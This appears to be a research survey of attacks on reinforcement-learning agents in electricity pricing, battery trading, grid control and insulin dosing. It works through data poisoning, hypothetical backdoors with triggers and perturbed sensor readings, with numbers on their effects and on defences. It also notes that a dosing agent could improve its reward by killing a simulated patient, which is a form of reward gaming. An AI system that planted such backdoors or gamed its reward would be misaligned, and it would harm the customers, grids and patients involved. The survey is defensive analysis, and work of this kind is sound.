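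One obstacle for RL is the amount of data it needs. Jang and colleagues report that earlier attempts required about 80 years of training data, or some 29,000 daily decisions. Twenty similar microgrids could collect that much in four years by pooling their data, but an attacker who controls a few of them can then influence the prices in all of them.

### Reversing the direction of learning

*Adversarial Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-Driven Energy Pricing* (Gunn, Jang and colleagues, 2022) studies a poisoning attack on an RL pricing agent. The attacker controls some of the microgrid controllers that supply the agent with data, and uses them to send altered trajectories. These are designed to make the agent's learning algorithm move in the opposite direction from the correct one.

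Many RL algorithms learn by estimating a gradient, which is the direction in which to change the network's weights $\theta$ to increase the return. In its simplest form, the estimate is an average over $n$ recorded decisions:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The last term points in the direction that makes action $a_i$ more likely in state $s_i$. The weight $w_i$ measures how much better the result was than expected. When $w_i$ is positive, the update makes the chosen prices more likely, and when it is negative, less likely. An attacker could therefore reverse a record's contribution by making a profitable day look like a bad one. Exaggerating the loss would make the reversed contribution larger.

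As an illustration, suppose that 90 honest controllers each push the gradient by +1 and 10 compromised ones each push it by $-k$. The average is

$$\frac{90 - 10k}{100}$$

Without an attack, the average across all 100 controllers would be 1. At $k = 1$ the average is 0.8, and at $k = 5$ it is 0.4, so the agent still improves but more slowly. At $k = 9$ the average is zero and the agent stops improving. Above $k = 9$ the average is negative, and each update makes the agent's prices less profitable. Real gradients have many components and a lot of random noise, so learning could break down before the average reaches zero.

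If the attacker holds a share $f$ of the controllers, the average changes sign when $k$ exceeds $(1 - f)/f$, which is 99 for 1% of controllers but only 2.3 for 30%. An attacker with few controllers can still change the sign by using a larger $k$, if the learning algorithm accepts such extreme data.

Gunn and colleagues found that altering the data from a small fraction of controllers made the agent learn much more slowly, and that larger changes led it to set prices that lost the aggregator money. Their abstract does not give the exact fraction or the size of the losses, so it is hard to judge how easy the attack would be. If the fraction is one controller in a hundred, a single careless microgrid operator could be enough to let an attacker in, but if it is one in ten, the attacker would have to break into several.

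The prosumers were also worse off, paying more for energy, using their batteries less and having higher peak demand. This is probably because using a battery saves money only if prices differ enough between hours. When the aggregator's prices no longer make it worthwhile to charge at noon and discharge in the evening, prosumers leave their batteries idle and draw more power from the grid at the peak. If the customers in Gunn and colleagues' study could switch to the utility, as they can in MicrogridLearn, their higher costs mainly mean that they saved less than they would have with a well-trained agent.

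The Berkeley dissertation also describes a training-time attack and a defence, and claims to be the first to propose poisoning RL during training. TrojDRL had already done so in 2019, although it planted a backdoor. The pricing attack needs no trigger and degrades the agent's behaviour all the time. Few attacks on RL have been shown on a system of this kind, though this one was shown only in simulation.

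### Removing the most influential data

Gunn and colleagues propose a defence that ranks trajectories by how strongly they affect the gradient, then leaves the top ones out of training. In the example with $k = 12$, each compromised controller has twelve times the influence of an honest one, so removing the ten most influential removes all the attackers, and the average goes from −0.3 back to 1.

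An attacker who knows about the defence can choose a smaller $k$. At $k = 1$, compromised controllers have no more influence than honest ones, so the defence cannot identify them. But they also do less damage, reducing the average from 1 to 0.8. The defence is useful even when it fails to find the attackers, because they must give up extreme data to avoid detection. This works only while attackers hold a minority of the controllers. If they hold half, $k = 1$ is enough to stop learning.

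The defence may also remove honest customers who happen to be unusual. Suppose that 85 ordinary controllers push by +1, five honest but unusual ones push by +4, and ten compromised ones push by −3. The average is

$$\frac{85 + 20 - 30}{100} = 0.75$$

Removing the ten most influential controllers removes all five unusual customers and only five of the attackers. The new average is

$$\frac{85 - 15}{90} \approx 0.78$$

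so the defence has hardly helped the agent, and it has discarded everything the unusual customers could have taught it. The attackers can bring this about deliberately by staying just below the most extreme honest values.

Jang and colleagues' simulations give some idea of how much honest customers might vary. The researchers drew solar and battery capacities from a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and, in the most varied setting, a standard deviation of 50, so about one draw in 44 would be at least twice the mean. A larger battery doesn't always produce a larger gradient, but it allows larger trades, and profits in money grow with them. Gunn and colleagues don't report in their abstract whether the defence removed honest customers with unusually large capacities. Scaling each microgrid's profit by its size before comparing influence would probably help, but it would not protect a microgrid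 with a different pattern of demand, such as a nightlife district where consumption rises as offices close.

Operators could also avoid the problem by not pooling data. Jang and colleagues compared three arrangements over 10,000 simulated days: agents that trained alone, agents that repeatedly averaged their networks into one, and agents that shared a central network but kept their own pricing policies (the personalised method). Across nine settings, training alone was the most profitable in four, averaging in one, and the personalised method in four. In a test with 20 moderately varied microgrids, the personalised method earned $4.8 million more than copying the utility's prices, and training alone earned $4.0 million more than copying them. An aggregator that fears poisoning would therefore sometimes lose little by training on its own data. But it would give up the personalised method's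 main advantage for new microgrids, whose agents start with much of what the others have learned.

Protecting privacy makes poisoning harder to detect. Consumption data can reveal when a family is away from home, so Jang and colleagues kept the raw data at each microgrid and sent only changes in network weights to a central server. The server has no customer records to check against meter readings or bills. In *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks*, Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues (2026) found that data poisoning raised errors by up to 131% when the same arrangement was used for energy forecasting, which does not involve RL.

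### Teaching an aggregator to overpay

Acharya and colleagues attacked a simpler learner that is closer to what utilities use. The aggregator offers customers a payment $\lambda$ for each kWh they don't use during a demand-response event, and assumes that customer $i$ will cut consumption by

$$x_i = \beta_{1,i} \lambda + \beta_{0,i}$$

After each event, the aggregator updates its estimates of $\beta_{1,i}$ (how strongly the customer responds to money) and $\beta_{0,i}$, and uses them to set the next payment. This is online regression rather than RL, because the aggregator fits a model of its customers and calculates the best payment from it.

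The attacker changes how much some customers cut their consumption, so that customers as a whole appear 5% less responsive to payments than they are, and the aggregator concludes that it has to pay more. For example, if it needs a cut of 100 kW and believes that customers will cut 50 kW for each dollar per kWh offered, it pays $2.00 per kWh. If it believes that they will cut only 47.5 kW, it pays about $2.11. (This ignores penalties and other terms in the real calculation.) A dishonest group of customers could use the attack to get paid more, or an attacker could make demand response so expensive that the aggregator cancels the event.

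Acharya and colleagues tested the attack on 50 simulated customers, created from the demand-response records of a New York University building. It worked with about 30% of the customers compromised, but it took 65 events. The records covered about 20, so an attacker might have to wait a long time. The attacker also has to choose customers carefully. The 30% are those the researchers ranked as contributing most to the aggregator's picture of the whole group.

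The attack takes this long partly because, to stay hidden, the customers together must still deliver the total reduction that the aggregator promised the utility in every event. An attacker who ignores this total needs fewer events, but the aggregator could notice the shortfall immediately. The simulated customers also cannot report cuts larger than their real capacity. These limits may explain why this attack needs many more participants than the "small fraction" in Gunn and colleagues' study, although the learners are too different for a direct comparison.

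The attack also depends on the aggregator learning from what customers do. Acharya and colleagues point out that it fails if the payment is fixed in advance, because false responses can't change it. However, fixing the payment makes the programme less efficient. An aggregator that updates its payments less often would get some of the protection with a smaller loss of efficiency, and would have more time to check the data.

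### False prices

An attacker can also manipulate electricity prices without interfering with the learning process. Acharya and colleagues simulated an attacker who changes a single payment offer on its way to customers in the university's microgrid, which has 13.4 MW of generating capacity. When the attacker multiplied the offer by 50, customers cut their consumption by about 21.5% more. Demand fell to 7.68 MW when the event began at 11:00 and jumped to 10.8 MW when it ended at 15:00.

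Generators cannot adjust instantly to changes this large. The microgrid's frequency rose to 1.018 times its normal value at the start and fell to 0.981 times at the end, equivalent to roughly 61.1 and 58.9 hertz on the 60-hertz American grid. Both values are outside the range of about 59.5 to 60.5 hertz, beyond which protective equipment may disconnect generators. The simulation shows how a false price could cause a physical fault, but a simple check would have rejected the $50 offer, since normal payments in the study were between $1 and $2 per kWh.

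Mukherjee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reversed the roles in *VAE-GAN Based Price Manipulation in Coordinated Local Energy Markets*, making the RL agents the traders in a simulated market. Each prosumer's agent observes the market price and its own demand, solar output and battery charge, then decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. The attacker is the utility, which uses a neural network trained on real price data to generate false but realistic prices. The utility also knows every prosumer's demand, generation and storage policy, which an outside attacker would find hard to learn.

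The table gives the average benefit per prosumer over 48 hours, in euros. A negative number means the average prosumer paid more than it earned.

| Prosumer's equipment | 20 prosumers, normal prices | 20 prosumers, false prices | 100 prosumers, normal prices | 100 prosumers, false prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither panels nor battery | −14.08 | −27.87 | −14.28 | −28.22 |
| Battery only | −5.40 | −13.31 | 0.69 | −7.51 |
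| Panels only | 3.29 | 1.06 | 8.03 | 7.08 |
| Panels and battery | 3.04 | 0.64 | 8.01 | 6.99 |

Customers with no equipment lost the most. Their costs nearly doubled because they were charged nearly twice as much. Their RL agents behaved the same way with false prices as with normal ones, because these customers had to buy all their power in either case. A household with no RL agent would have seen the same increase. For these customers, the study mainly measures the effect of overcharging rather than weaknesses in RL.

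The prosumers with batteries are more informative because they have real choices to make. Agents with a 5 kWh battery and no panels did nothing 4.0% of the time at normal prices and 7.7% at false ones. With a 13 kWh battery, the share rose only from 3.3% to 4.7%. False prices therefore changed some decisions, and more storage seemed to make agents less sensitive to them. But the study doesn't separate money lost through worse decisions from money lost through worse prices.

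Mukherjee and colleagues say in one place that the utility raises the price when prosumers buy, and in the next that it lowers it. Their formula for the benefits uses a higher price for purchases and a lower one for sales, which fits the losses in the table. They also conclude that prosumers with panels suffered particularly in larger markets, but in their figures these prosumers lost more in the small market (€2.23 to €2.40) than in the large one (€0.95 to €1.02).

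Prosumers' agents may also be vulnerable to run-time attacks. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) studies small changes to an energy controller's observations that alter how much power it draws.

### What a backdoor could do to prices

None of these studies planted a backdoor in a pricing agent, so the effects of one can only be inferred. The closest experiment is in *Impact analysis of adversarial attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, which simulates backdoors in an agent that controls a microgrid's voltage and frequency. Training a pricing agent on real customers would take decades, so it needs a simulator, and a malicious simulator is one plausible way to plant a backdoor.

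Poisoning that slows learning gives an attacker little control, and the losses show up in the aggregator's accounts. A backdoored agent could set good prices throughout testing and then set the attacker's prices on a day the attacker chooses. F-Secure's *Threat analysis of a reinforcement learning trading algorithm* lists manipulating energy prices for profit as a possible goal of attacks on trading agents in a proposed energy marketplace.

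Suppose the target action is to offer 60 cents per kWh for power at seven in the evening. An attacker with a 100 kWh battery charges it at noon for 10 cents per kWh and sells the energy back that evening. Ignoring losses in the battery, the attacker pays $10, receives $60 and makes $50. The aggregator can resell the energy to the utility for only 5 cents per kWh, so it loses $55. But every other prosumer sees the same offer. If ten others also sell 100 kWh each, the aggregator loses $605, while the attacker still makes only $50. The backdoor is therefore better suited to sabotage, perhaps by a competitor, than to theft.

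A price limit would prevent most of this. The aggregator never has a good reason to pay prosumers more than the utility charges, because it could buy the same power from the utility for less. It also has no good reason to sell power for less than the utility would pay. Software outside the agent could therefore keep all prices between the utility's buying and selling prices without blocking any worthwhile trade. With the limit at 20 cents, the attacker in the example would make $10 instead of $50.

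The attacker would also have to get the trigger into the agent's observations. In MicrogridLearn, these include the total energy that prosumers bought and sold the day before. An attacker who controls one of ten similar buildings controls only about a tenth of that total, and the other nine buildings' share varies from day to day. Huang and colleagues' robot experiments suggest that a trigger covering only part of an observation often fails unless the attacker has trained the backdoor for it. The solar forecast would be an easier target if the aggregator gets it from an outside supplier, because one false forecast could change all 24 values.

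Price limits would give less protection against an attack on the physical grid. A backdoored agent could set a very low selling price for one hour, and automatic scheduling software would tend to charge all the batteries then. Acharya and colleagues' attacker needed a fifty-fold change in payments to disturb the grid's frequency, but the customers in that attack had to cut back on power they wanted to use. Charging a battery an hour earlier has almost no downside for its owner, so a much smaller price difference, well within the limits, might cause a sudden peak in demand.

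## Battery trading and grid control

A battery's owner can train an RL agent to decide when to buy electricity, when to sell it and in which market. Grid operators have the related problem of keeping power flowing safely as supply, demand and line conditions change. Researchers have attacked agents for both jobs in simulation, mostly after training rather than during it.

### How a battery earns money

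In much of Europe, a battery's owner can earn money in three kinds of market. The day-ahead market is an auction that sets a price for each period of the next day. In the intraday market, traders revise their positions until shortly before delivery, as forecasts of wind, sun and demand improve. In balancing markets, the grid operator pays for power that it can call on at short notice to keep supply equal to demand.

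Suppose a battery's owner buys 2 MWh for delivery at noon at €20 per MWh and, after losses in the battery, sells 1.8 MWh for delivery at 7 pm at €120 per MWh. The profit is €216 − €40 = €176. During the afternoon, the intraday price for 7 pm falls to €60 and the price for 8 pm rises to €150. The owner can buy back the first sale for €108 and sell the same energy an hour later for €270, which raises the profit to €338. The owner could instead have earned a fee for holding the energy in reserve for the grid operator, but then could not have sold it in the evening.

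Battery trading suits RL because each choice limits the later ones. If the agent sold all the battery's charge at the first decent price, it would have none left to sell at the peak. The agent observes the battery's charge, the time, and current and forecast prices, and its reward is the money earned. Traditional methods, such as linear programming, calculate a schedule from a forecast. Kodaira (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Action*, reviews work on battery scheduling and concludes that RL adapts better than these methods when conditions are uncertain.

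*Learning a Local Trading Strategy* (2024) tested reinforcement learning (RL) agents on large batteries built next to solar farms. The agents earned on average 61% of what a controller with perfect knowledge of the future could have earned, and 96% in the best case. No real controller can reach 100%. On average, RL beat other advanced control methods, and it moved more solar energy into the hours of high demand than simple rules did.

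### Who uses it

Old market prices are a fairer test for a trading agent than for the price-setting agents in the previous section. One small battery barely changes the market price, so past prices can be used to estimate roughly what it would have earned. Most published work has got about as far as simulations on past data. For example, researchers at the University of Tsukuba simulated an agent for solar panels and a battery on real market data from Japan, where sellers must submit a plan in advance and pay a penalty if they deliver a different amount. The agent's penalties were about 47% lower than under conventional control and 26% lower than with other deep RL models.

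An RL battery controller for a greenhouse in Sweden, developed by Funaki and Solis, is also at the second deployment stage, replay on real records. It uses short-term forecasts of consumption and solar output to decide when to use the battery, and doesn't trade in wholesale markets. According to Karlstad University's *Adaptive Battery Reduces Energy Costs and Peak Power Demand in Greenhouses* (2026), it cut variable electricity costs by 2.2% in February and 2.7% in March, and reduced peak demand, which determines part of the bill, by up to 24%. The results cover only two months at one site. Karlstad University's *Greenhouse lighting using locally produced renewable energy* reports that staff can already control the battery remotely, so a supervised trial should be feasible.

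*Live Evaluation of Rule-Based, Model Predictive, and Reinforcement Learning Battery Control* (Ludolfinger and Martens, 2026) goes further, comparing three controllers live on a battery in a student dormitory. The model predictive controller plans ahead from a forecast, carries out the first step and then plans again. The comparison is a supervised trial, although it concerns a building's battery and not a trading desk. *Operational Planning of Battery Energy Storage Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Shibata, Minotsu and Fukuda) presents work by Japan's Electric Power Development Company on batteries in microgrids, where the agent has to support the grid as well as make a profit.

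None of these projects shows an RL agent placing its own bids in a live wholesale market. Trading firms may well use such agents without publishing their methods. Many advertise "AI" or automated trading, but those terms could equally describe a system in which a neural network forecasts prices and a conventional program calculates the schedule.

Grid operators have been similarly cautious. The best-known RL agents for running a transmission grid come from Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of contests started by the French operator RTE and held entirely in simulation. In China, engineers working with State Grid reported in 2020 that they had connected a prototype RL program for voltage control to a control centre in Jiangsu province. They evaluated it on snapshots of the real grid, a more limited step than letting it run the grid unsupervised.

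### False readings in a house with a battery

Broda-Milian and colleagues attacked agents in CityLearn, a simulator that uses real data from homes in California. Each agent controlled one house's battery to reduce the electricity the house drew from the grid. The attacker could alter the data the agent received, including the weather, prices and the battery's charge. In most of the tests, the attacker also had a copy of the agent's neural network.

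With no attack, an agent trained with PPO cut the house's consumption to 88% of its level without a controller. The first attacks were designed only to make the agent choose a different action. They succeeded about 99% of the time, but consumption rose only to between 91% and 93% of that level. The agent had 20 charging and discharging levels to choose from, and moving to a neighbouring level makes little difference to consumption.

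To do more damage, Broda-Milian and colleagues trained a second agent to find the worst action at every step, then altered the readings until the first agent took it. This raised consumption to 3.27, but they had to change the temperature readings by several degrees, which anyone looking at the data would notice.

The new method lies between these two attacks. It sorts the agent's actions into charging and discharging, then looks for a small change to the readings that switches the agent's choice from one group to the other. It was most effective against an agent trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm whose agents can choose any power level in a continuous range. When the attacker could change readings by up to 5% of their range, an ordinary attack reversed 27% of the SAC agent's decisions and raised consumption to 1.02. The new method reversed 95.7% and raised consumption to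 1.24, which is worse for the house than having no controller.

In a stealthier version, they limited most changes to 3% of each reading's range (less than one degree if temperatures vary by 30 degrees over the year) and did not change the clock or the solar output. The table shows how much worse each agent performed, in percentage points of the level without a controller. Ramping measures how sharply demand changes from hour to hour.

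| Measure | PPO, 20 power levels | PPO, continuous power | SAC, continuous power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity consumption | +2.5 | +10.4 | +8.5 |
| Daily peaks | +6.0 | +9.3 | +27.3 |
| Ramping | +14.2 | +15.6 | +12.3 |

Broda-Milian and colleagues conclude that restricting an agent to a fixed set of power levels makes it more robust without worsening its normal performance. The claim about normal performance holds for consumption and peaks, but the SAC agent did slightly better on ramping. The comparison between the two PPO agents is also imperfect, because the continuous one needed a different reward and 80 times as much training.

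A statistical test comparing the altered readings with the originals did not detect the stealthy attack, but a second test, on the changes from one reading to the next, did. The attack calculates each false reading separately, so the series changes abruptly, whereas real weather changes smoothly. Detection would be harder for a defender, who would not have the researchers' original readings for comparison.

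An attacker without a copy of the agent can train an imitation from a record of its observations and actions. With this imitation, an attack had to change the readings by about 13% of their range to cancel the savings of the agent with 20 levels, and by 5% or 6% for the other two agents. Changes above 3% were statistically detectable. Random errors of up to 20% had no significant effect, so an agent that tolerates faulty sensors may still be vulnerable to deliberately chosen false readings.

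The researchers also trained the PPO agent against an artificial attacker. The hardened agent lost less performance in every attack, but it used more electricity under normal conditions. They judged that the protection didn't justify the extra electricity for a single house, but might for a hydroelectric plant or a very large battery.

### False price forecasts in a factory

*Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) is a useful comparison because it uses a conventional optimiser instead of an RL agent to schedule factory production. Kortmann and Cramer trained a neural network to forecast German day-ahead electricity prices from the previous day's prices and from forecasts of load, wind and sun. The optimiser then scheduled production for the cheapest hours. The attacker altered the network's inputs.

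They compared an attack that made the price forecast as wrong as possible with a "mirror" attack that tried to turn the day's price curve upside down. The first attack caused forecasting errors two to three times as large but cost the factories less. Suppose the true prices are €40 at noon and €120 in the evening. If the forecast is €140 and €220, both prices are wrong by €100, but the factory still runs at noon. If the forecast is €90 and €70, both are wrong by only €50, but the factory moves production to the evening, where each MWh costs €80 more. Broda-Milian and colleagues found much the same with their battery, where nearly every action could be wrong without much harm until the attack reversed charging and discharging.

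Kortmann and Cramer considered an attack stealthy if it changed the inputs by no more than about a tenth of a standard deviation. All four industrial processes they studied kept more than 90% of the savings from flexible production under the mirror attack at that limit. A 100 MW plant that makes hydrogen from water would have saved €896,000 in November 2024, and the attack reduced that saving by €40,900. Changes five times as large, which a person would easily spot, reduced it by €785,500. An aluminium plant lost more than its entire saving at that level. Attacks did more damage in winter than in summer, when abundant solar power gives the price curve a shape that is hard to reverse.

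By the same measure, the stealthy attack in CityLearn removed about a fifth of the savings of the agent with 20 power levels and about 70% of the SAC agent's, assuming both saved 12% beforehand. Part of the difference may be that the factory's storage and production limits are fixed in its optimiser, so false data can change only the prices it uses, whereas an RL agent's whole decision passes through its network. But the two studies used different equipment and different definitions of a stealthy attack, so the comparison is only suggestive.

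### Cutting power lines

In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) attacked prize-winning agents from the Learning to Run a Power Network contests. These agents prevent overloads by changing how lines connect inside substations and by adjusting generator output. The attacker disconnected power lines but left the agents' observations accurate.

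The attacker was also an RL agent, whose reward was the negative of the grid agent's. It could cut one line every 50 five-minute steps, or roughly every four hours, choosing from only about a sixth of the lines. Pan and colleagues excluded any line whose loss would cause an immediate blackout. The main test grid had 36 substations and 59 lines, and each run lasted up to 864 steps, or three days.

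The agent that won one 2020 grid-control contest normally completed all 864 five-minute steps. It lasted 104 steps on average when an attacker cut power lines at random, and seven steps, or 35 minutes, against an attacker trained to choose which lines to cut. In most runs, a single well-chosen cut caused a blackout. Random cuts alone did much of the damage, and storms and equipment faults also disconnect lines, so the agent wasn't ready to run a grid even without an attacker.

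Pan and colleagues trained an attacker against one winning agent, from the Korean institute KAIST, and then used it against a different contestant's agent, whose average survival time fell from 451 steps to 98. This suggests that hiding the agent's code would not have helped much. The attacker had apparently learned which lines the grid depends on, and these are much the same whichever agent controls it.

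Pan and colleagues then trained the KAIST agent further while an attacker cut lines. The table shows the average number of steps before a blackout, with and without this training.

| Additional training | No attack | Random cuts | Cuts favouring busy lines | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| With random cuts | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| With the trained attacker | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

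The version trained against the strongest attacker also did best when nobody attacked it, completing every run. This is the opposite of what happened in CityLearn, perhaps because the contest grids already included line outages, which the training prepared the agent to handle. Longer training alone doesn't explain the result, since the same amount of training with random cuts helped little. Even so, the improved agent lasted only about 28 hours against the trained attacker. That attacker's policy stayed fixed while the agent trained, so a new attacker trained against the improved agent might do better.

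### A microgrid controller, and what these attacks say about poisoning

*Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid Control* (2025), from a US national laboratory, tested an agent that keeps voltage and frequency steady in a microgrid cut off from the main grid. The researchers trained it with DQN, then simulated attacks on the measurements it received and the commands it sent. When given large false readings, the controller could not determine the microgrid's state, but operators could detect the false readings fairly easily. Subtler manipulation that varied with the microgrid's state also significantly degraded control, and conventional monitoring missed it. Attacks on several channels at once had severe effects, making frequency and voltage briefly unstable. The abstract gives no figures for these effects.

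The study lists "backdoors" and "reward poisoning" among its attacks, but it applies them to an agent that had already finished training. Waiting for a certain state and then altering a measurement is a run-time attack, not a backdoor. False rewards affect a policy only if the agent is still learning. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether somebody could corrupt such a controller during training.

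The same is true of the CityLearn and contest results, but they do show how much harm a wrong action could do, whatever its cause. The most damaging attack in CityLearn was easy to spot because the attacker had to change the readings a great deal to overcome what the agent had learned. A poisoned agent might have learned to take those harmful actions during training, so it would need only a small trigger, or none, and a check on the readings might find nothing wrong. The training that protected the KAIST agent might not help either, because the practice attacks would be unlikely to include the trigger.

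Direct evidence on poisoning is scarce. In *Data Poisoning*, Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) reviewed attacks on machine learning in power grids and found far more work on run-time attacks than on poisoning. Their main example of poisoned RL is the pricing attack by Gunn and colleagues. Agah and colleagues attribute the gap in research to a common assumption that training is secure. That assumption looks doubtful for batteries, whose owners may buy an agent from a supplier and never see its simulator or training data.

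### Many batteries at once

Together, 100,000 home batteries of 5 kW each can supply 500 MW. If they all switched from discharging to charging, demand on the grid would jump by 1,000 MW, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Broda-Milian and colleagues cite a simulation of the Polish grid in which an attacker controlling less than 5% of total load could cause cascading failures by choosing the right moment.

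To do this with false readings, an attacker would have to gain access to the sensors in many homes or to a data feed the homes share. A backdoor could make this easier if a supplier installed copies of one backdoored agent in every home. The attacker would then need only a trigger that all the copies observe at about the same time, such as an unusual value in a shared price or weather forecast. Nobody has demonstrated this on batteries.

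Under normal conditions, RL may make batteries less likely to charge and discharge at the same time. *Learning a Local Trading Strategy* found that agents at different sites behaved more differently from one another than simple rules did, which reduces sudden changes in supply. But these agents could still share a backdoor, and its trigger would make them act alike. Agents that share information create another risk. In *Vulnerability Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Distributed Secondary Voltage Control in Microgrids*, Taher and Sarwat (2026) studied cooperating voltage controllers in a simulated microgrid with six power sources. They point out that such controllers rely on shared measurements, communication and reward signals that an attacker could target.

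Several safeguards can help prevent an agent's bad decision from causing a blackout. A battery's inverter limits its power, and its management system prevents it from overcharging, whatever the agent requests. Grid operators hold reserves for the sudden loss of a large power station, and these reserves would also cover some of a sudden jump in demand. Protection relays disconnect overloaded lines before they are damaged, although each disconnection pushes more power onto the remaining lines. Human operators can also intervene, but probably not in the first few seconds. In trading, an order limit equal to the battery's capacity would stop a faulty agent from selling more energy than the battery can hold.

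EU law already requires some of these trading controls. A 2024 revision added rules on algorithmic trading to REMIT, the EU's regulation on wholesale energy markets. Firms that trade by algorithm must tell their national regulator and ACER, the EU's energy regulation agency. They must have trading limits, safeguards against erroneous orders, and plans for system failures, and must test and monitor their systems. A regulator can ask how an algorithm works and how the firm tested it. These duties apply whether or not the algorithm uses RL, and they are separate from those in the EU AI Act. They don't specifically require a firm to check its training data. A backdoored agent could pass an ordinary test, though the trading limits would still restrict what it could do.

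The main recent guidance for physical equipment is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia and several other countries published in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as substations and power plants. The non-binding document advises operators to understand the risks of AI, use it only where there is a good case for it, test it continuously, and keep human oversight and a way to fail safely. For a battery, failing safely can be as simple as switching the agent off. In the CityLearn house, that would raise electricity consumption by about 14%, whereas the most damaging attack on the running agent almost quadrupled it.

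## Insulin dosing by learned policies

Too much insulin can kill within hours, and a person with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within a day without insulin. Switching off a faulty dosing agent is therefore more dangerous than switching off a faulty battery agent, which costs its owner some money. Researchers have trained RL agents to choose doses for simulated patients and, in a small hospital trial, to recommend doses for real ones. The automatic insulin pumps on sale today mostly use older methods.

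### Diabetes and the closed loop

Insulin is a hormone that lets the body take glucose out of the blood. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the pancreatic cells that make insulin, so the person has to take insulin for life. In type 2 diabetes, the body responds weakly to insulin and may gradually make less of it. Many people with type 2 manage for years with diet and tablets, but some eventually need insulin too.

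A continuous glucose monitor is a small sensor under the skin that estimates blood glucose about every five minutes. An insulin pump delivers insulin through a thin tube under the skin. In a closed loop, or artificial pancreas, a control program reads the monitor, works out a dose and sends it to the pump. Most people with a closed loop use a hybrid closed loop, in which they still have to enter when they eat and roughly how much carbohydrate the meal contains.

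Doctors often judge glucose control by time in range, the share of time spent between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), or 3.9 to 10.0 millimoles per litre (mmol/L). Glucose above this range damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years. Glucose below it, called hypoglycaemia, can cause confusion, coma and death.

### Why the controller is always late

Insulin injected under the skin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect and keeps working for several hours. A meal raises glucose sooner than that, so people usually take a large dose, called a bolus, before they eat. If nobody announces the meal, the controller has to infer it from rising glucose. Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, tested a neural network for this task. It detected 83.3% of meals, on average 25.9 minutes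 after they began. With that delay, insulin for a noon lunch would start at about 12:26 and reach its full effect at about 1:30 or later.

A controller that gives a larger dose to make up for the delay risks causing an overdose later. About one in six of the meals the network detected had not taken place, and a full bolus for such a meal would be dangerous. A pump can stop delivering insulin but can't remove what it has already delivered. If one unit lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, two unnecessary units given at 130 mg/dL would take it towards 30 over the next few hours, unless the person noticed and ate some sugar.

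### Dosing as an RL problem

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained agents to dose insulin. Every five minutes, the agent chooses the next dose based on the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses, 48 values of each. It doesn't observe meals, the insulin still under the skin or the true blood glucose, so it has to infer them from this history.

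The reward is the negative of a medical risk score. With $b_t$ as the glucose reading in mg/dL, it is

$$r_t = -10\left[3.35506\left((\ln b_t)^{0.8353} - 3.7932\right)\right]^2$$

The reward is zero at about 139 mg/dL. It is about −8 at 210 mg/dL and −22 at 70, although the two readings are about equally far from 139. High glucose scores as badly as a reading of 70 only when it reaches 280, and at 50 the reward falls to about −50. (Fox and colleagues print one bracket in a different place, but their version would not give equal scores at 70 and 280, as they intend.)

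This reward is never positive, so a longer run usually has a worse total. The simulator ends a run if glucose falls below 10 or rises above 1,000 mg/dL, so an agent could improve its return by quickly killing the patient. Fox and colleagues therefore subtracted 100,000 from the reward when a run ended this way. In a test on six simulated patients, this penalty reduced the share of runs with a catastrophic failure (glucose below 5 mg/dL) from 4.2% to 0.2%. An attacker able to edit the training code could undo that improvement by deleting the penalty, without a trigger or false data.

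### Results in simulation

Fox and colleagues used an open-source version of the UVA/Padova simulator, which models how the body absorbs food and responds to insulin. Its 30 virtual patients are ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. The main comparison was with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard formula that sets the dose from how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. The table gives medians over ten-day runs, except in the last column.

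| Controller | Meals announced | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL | Runs with catastrophic failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | No | 71.7% | 1.98% | 0.12% |
| RL | No | 72.7% | 0.73% | 0.07% |
| RL adapted from another patient | No | 71.9% | 1.04% | 0.22% |
| Idealised manual dosing | Yes | 71.1% | 2.60% | 0.26% |
| PID with meal doses | Yes | 76.5% | 3.23% | 0.00% |
| RL with meal doses | Yes | 77.1% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

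Without meal announcements, RL barely improved time in range, but it cut the time patients spent with low glucose from about 29 minutes a day to 11. They spent slightly more time above 180 mg/dL, as one would expect from a reward that treats low glucose as worse than high glucose. RL delivered most of its insulin for a meal within an hour, while PID took more than 90 minutes.

According to the paper's abstract, RL reduced total time below 70 mg/dL by 99.8%, from 4,610 days to 6. This figure appears to compare idealised manual dosing with RL plus meal doses, and it does not fit the main results. A quarter of those RL runs spent at least 0.9% of their time below 70 mg/dL, so the total across all 90,000 simulated days must be at least 200 days. The smaller improvements in the table are safer to rely on.

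The study also gives evidence of how hard these agents are to test. The agents adapted from another patient had 20 catastrophic failures in 9,000 runs, but none in the first 12 years of simulated data (about 450 runs). If failures were independent, a test of 450 runs would show none about 37% of the time.

Even without an attack, training produced many dangerous policies. When Fox and colleagues used the final version of each network, almost half the test runs ended in catastrophic failure. They reduced the failure rate to 0.07% by testing every version on separate simulated days, rejecting any that let glucose fall below 30 mg/dL, and choosing the remaining version with the lowest risk score. Corrupting this selection test could therefore be as harmful as corrupting the training.

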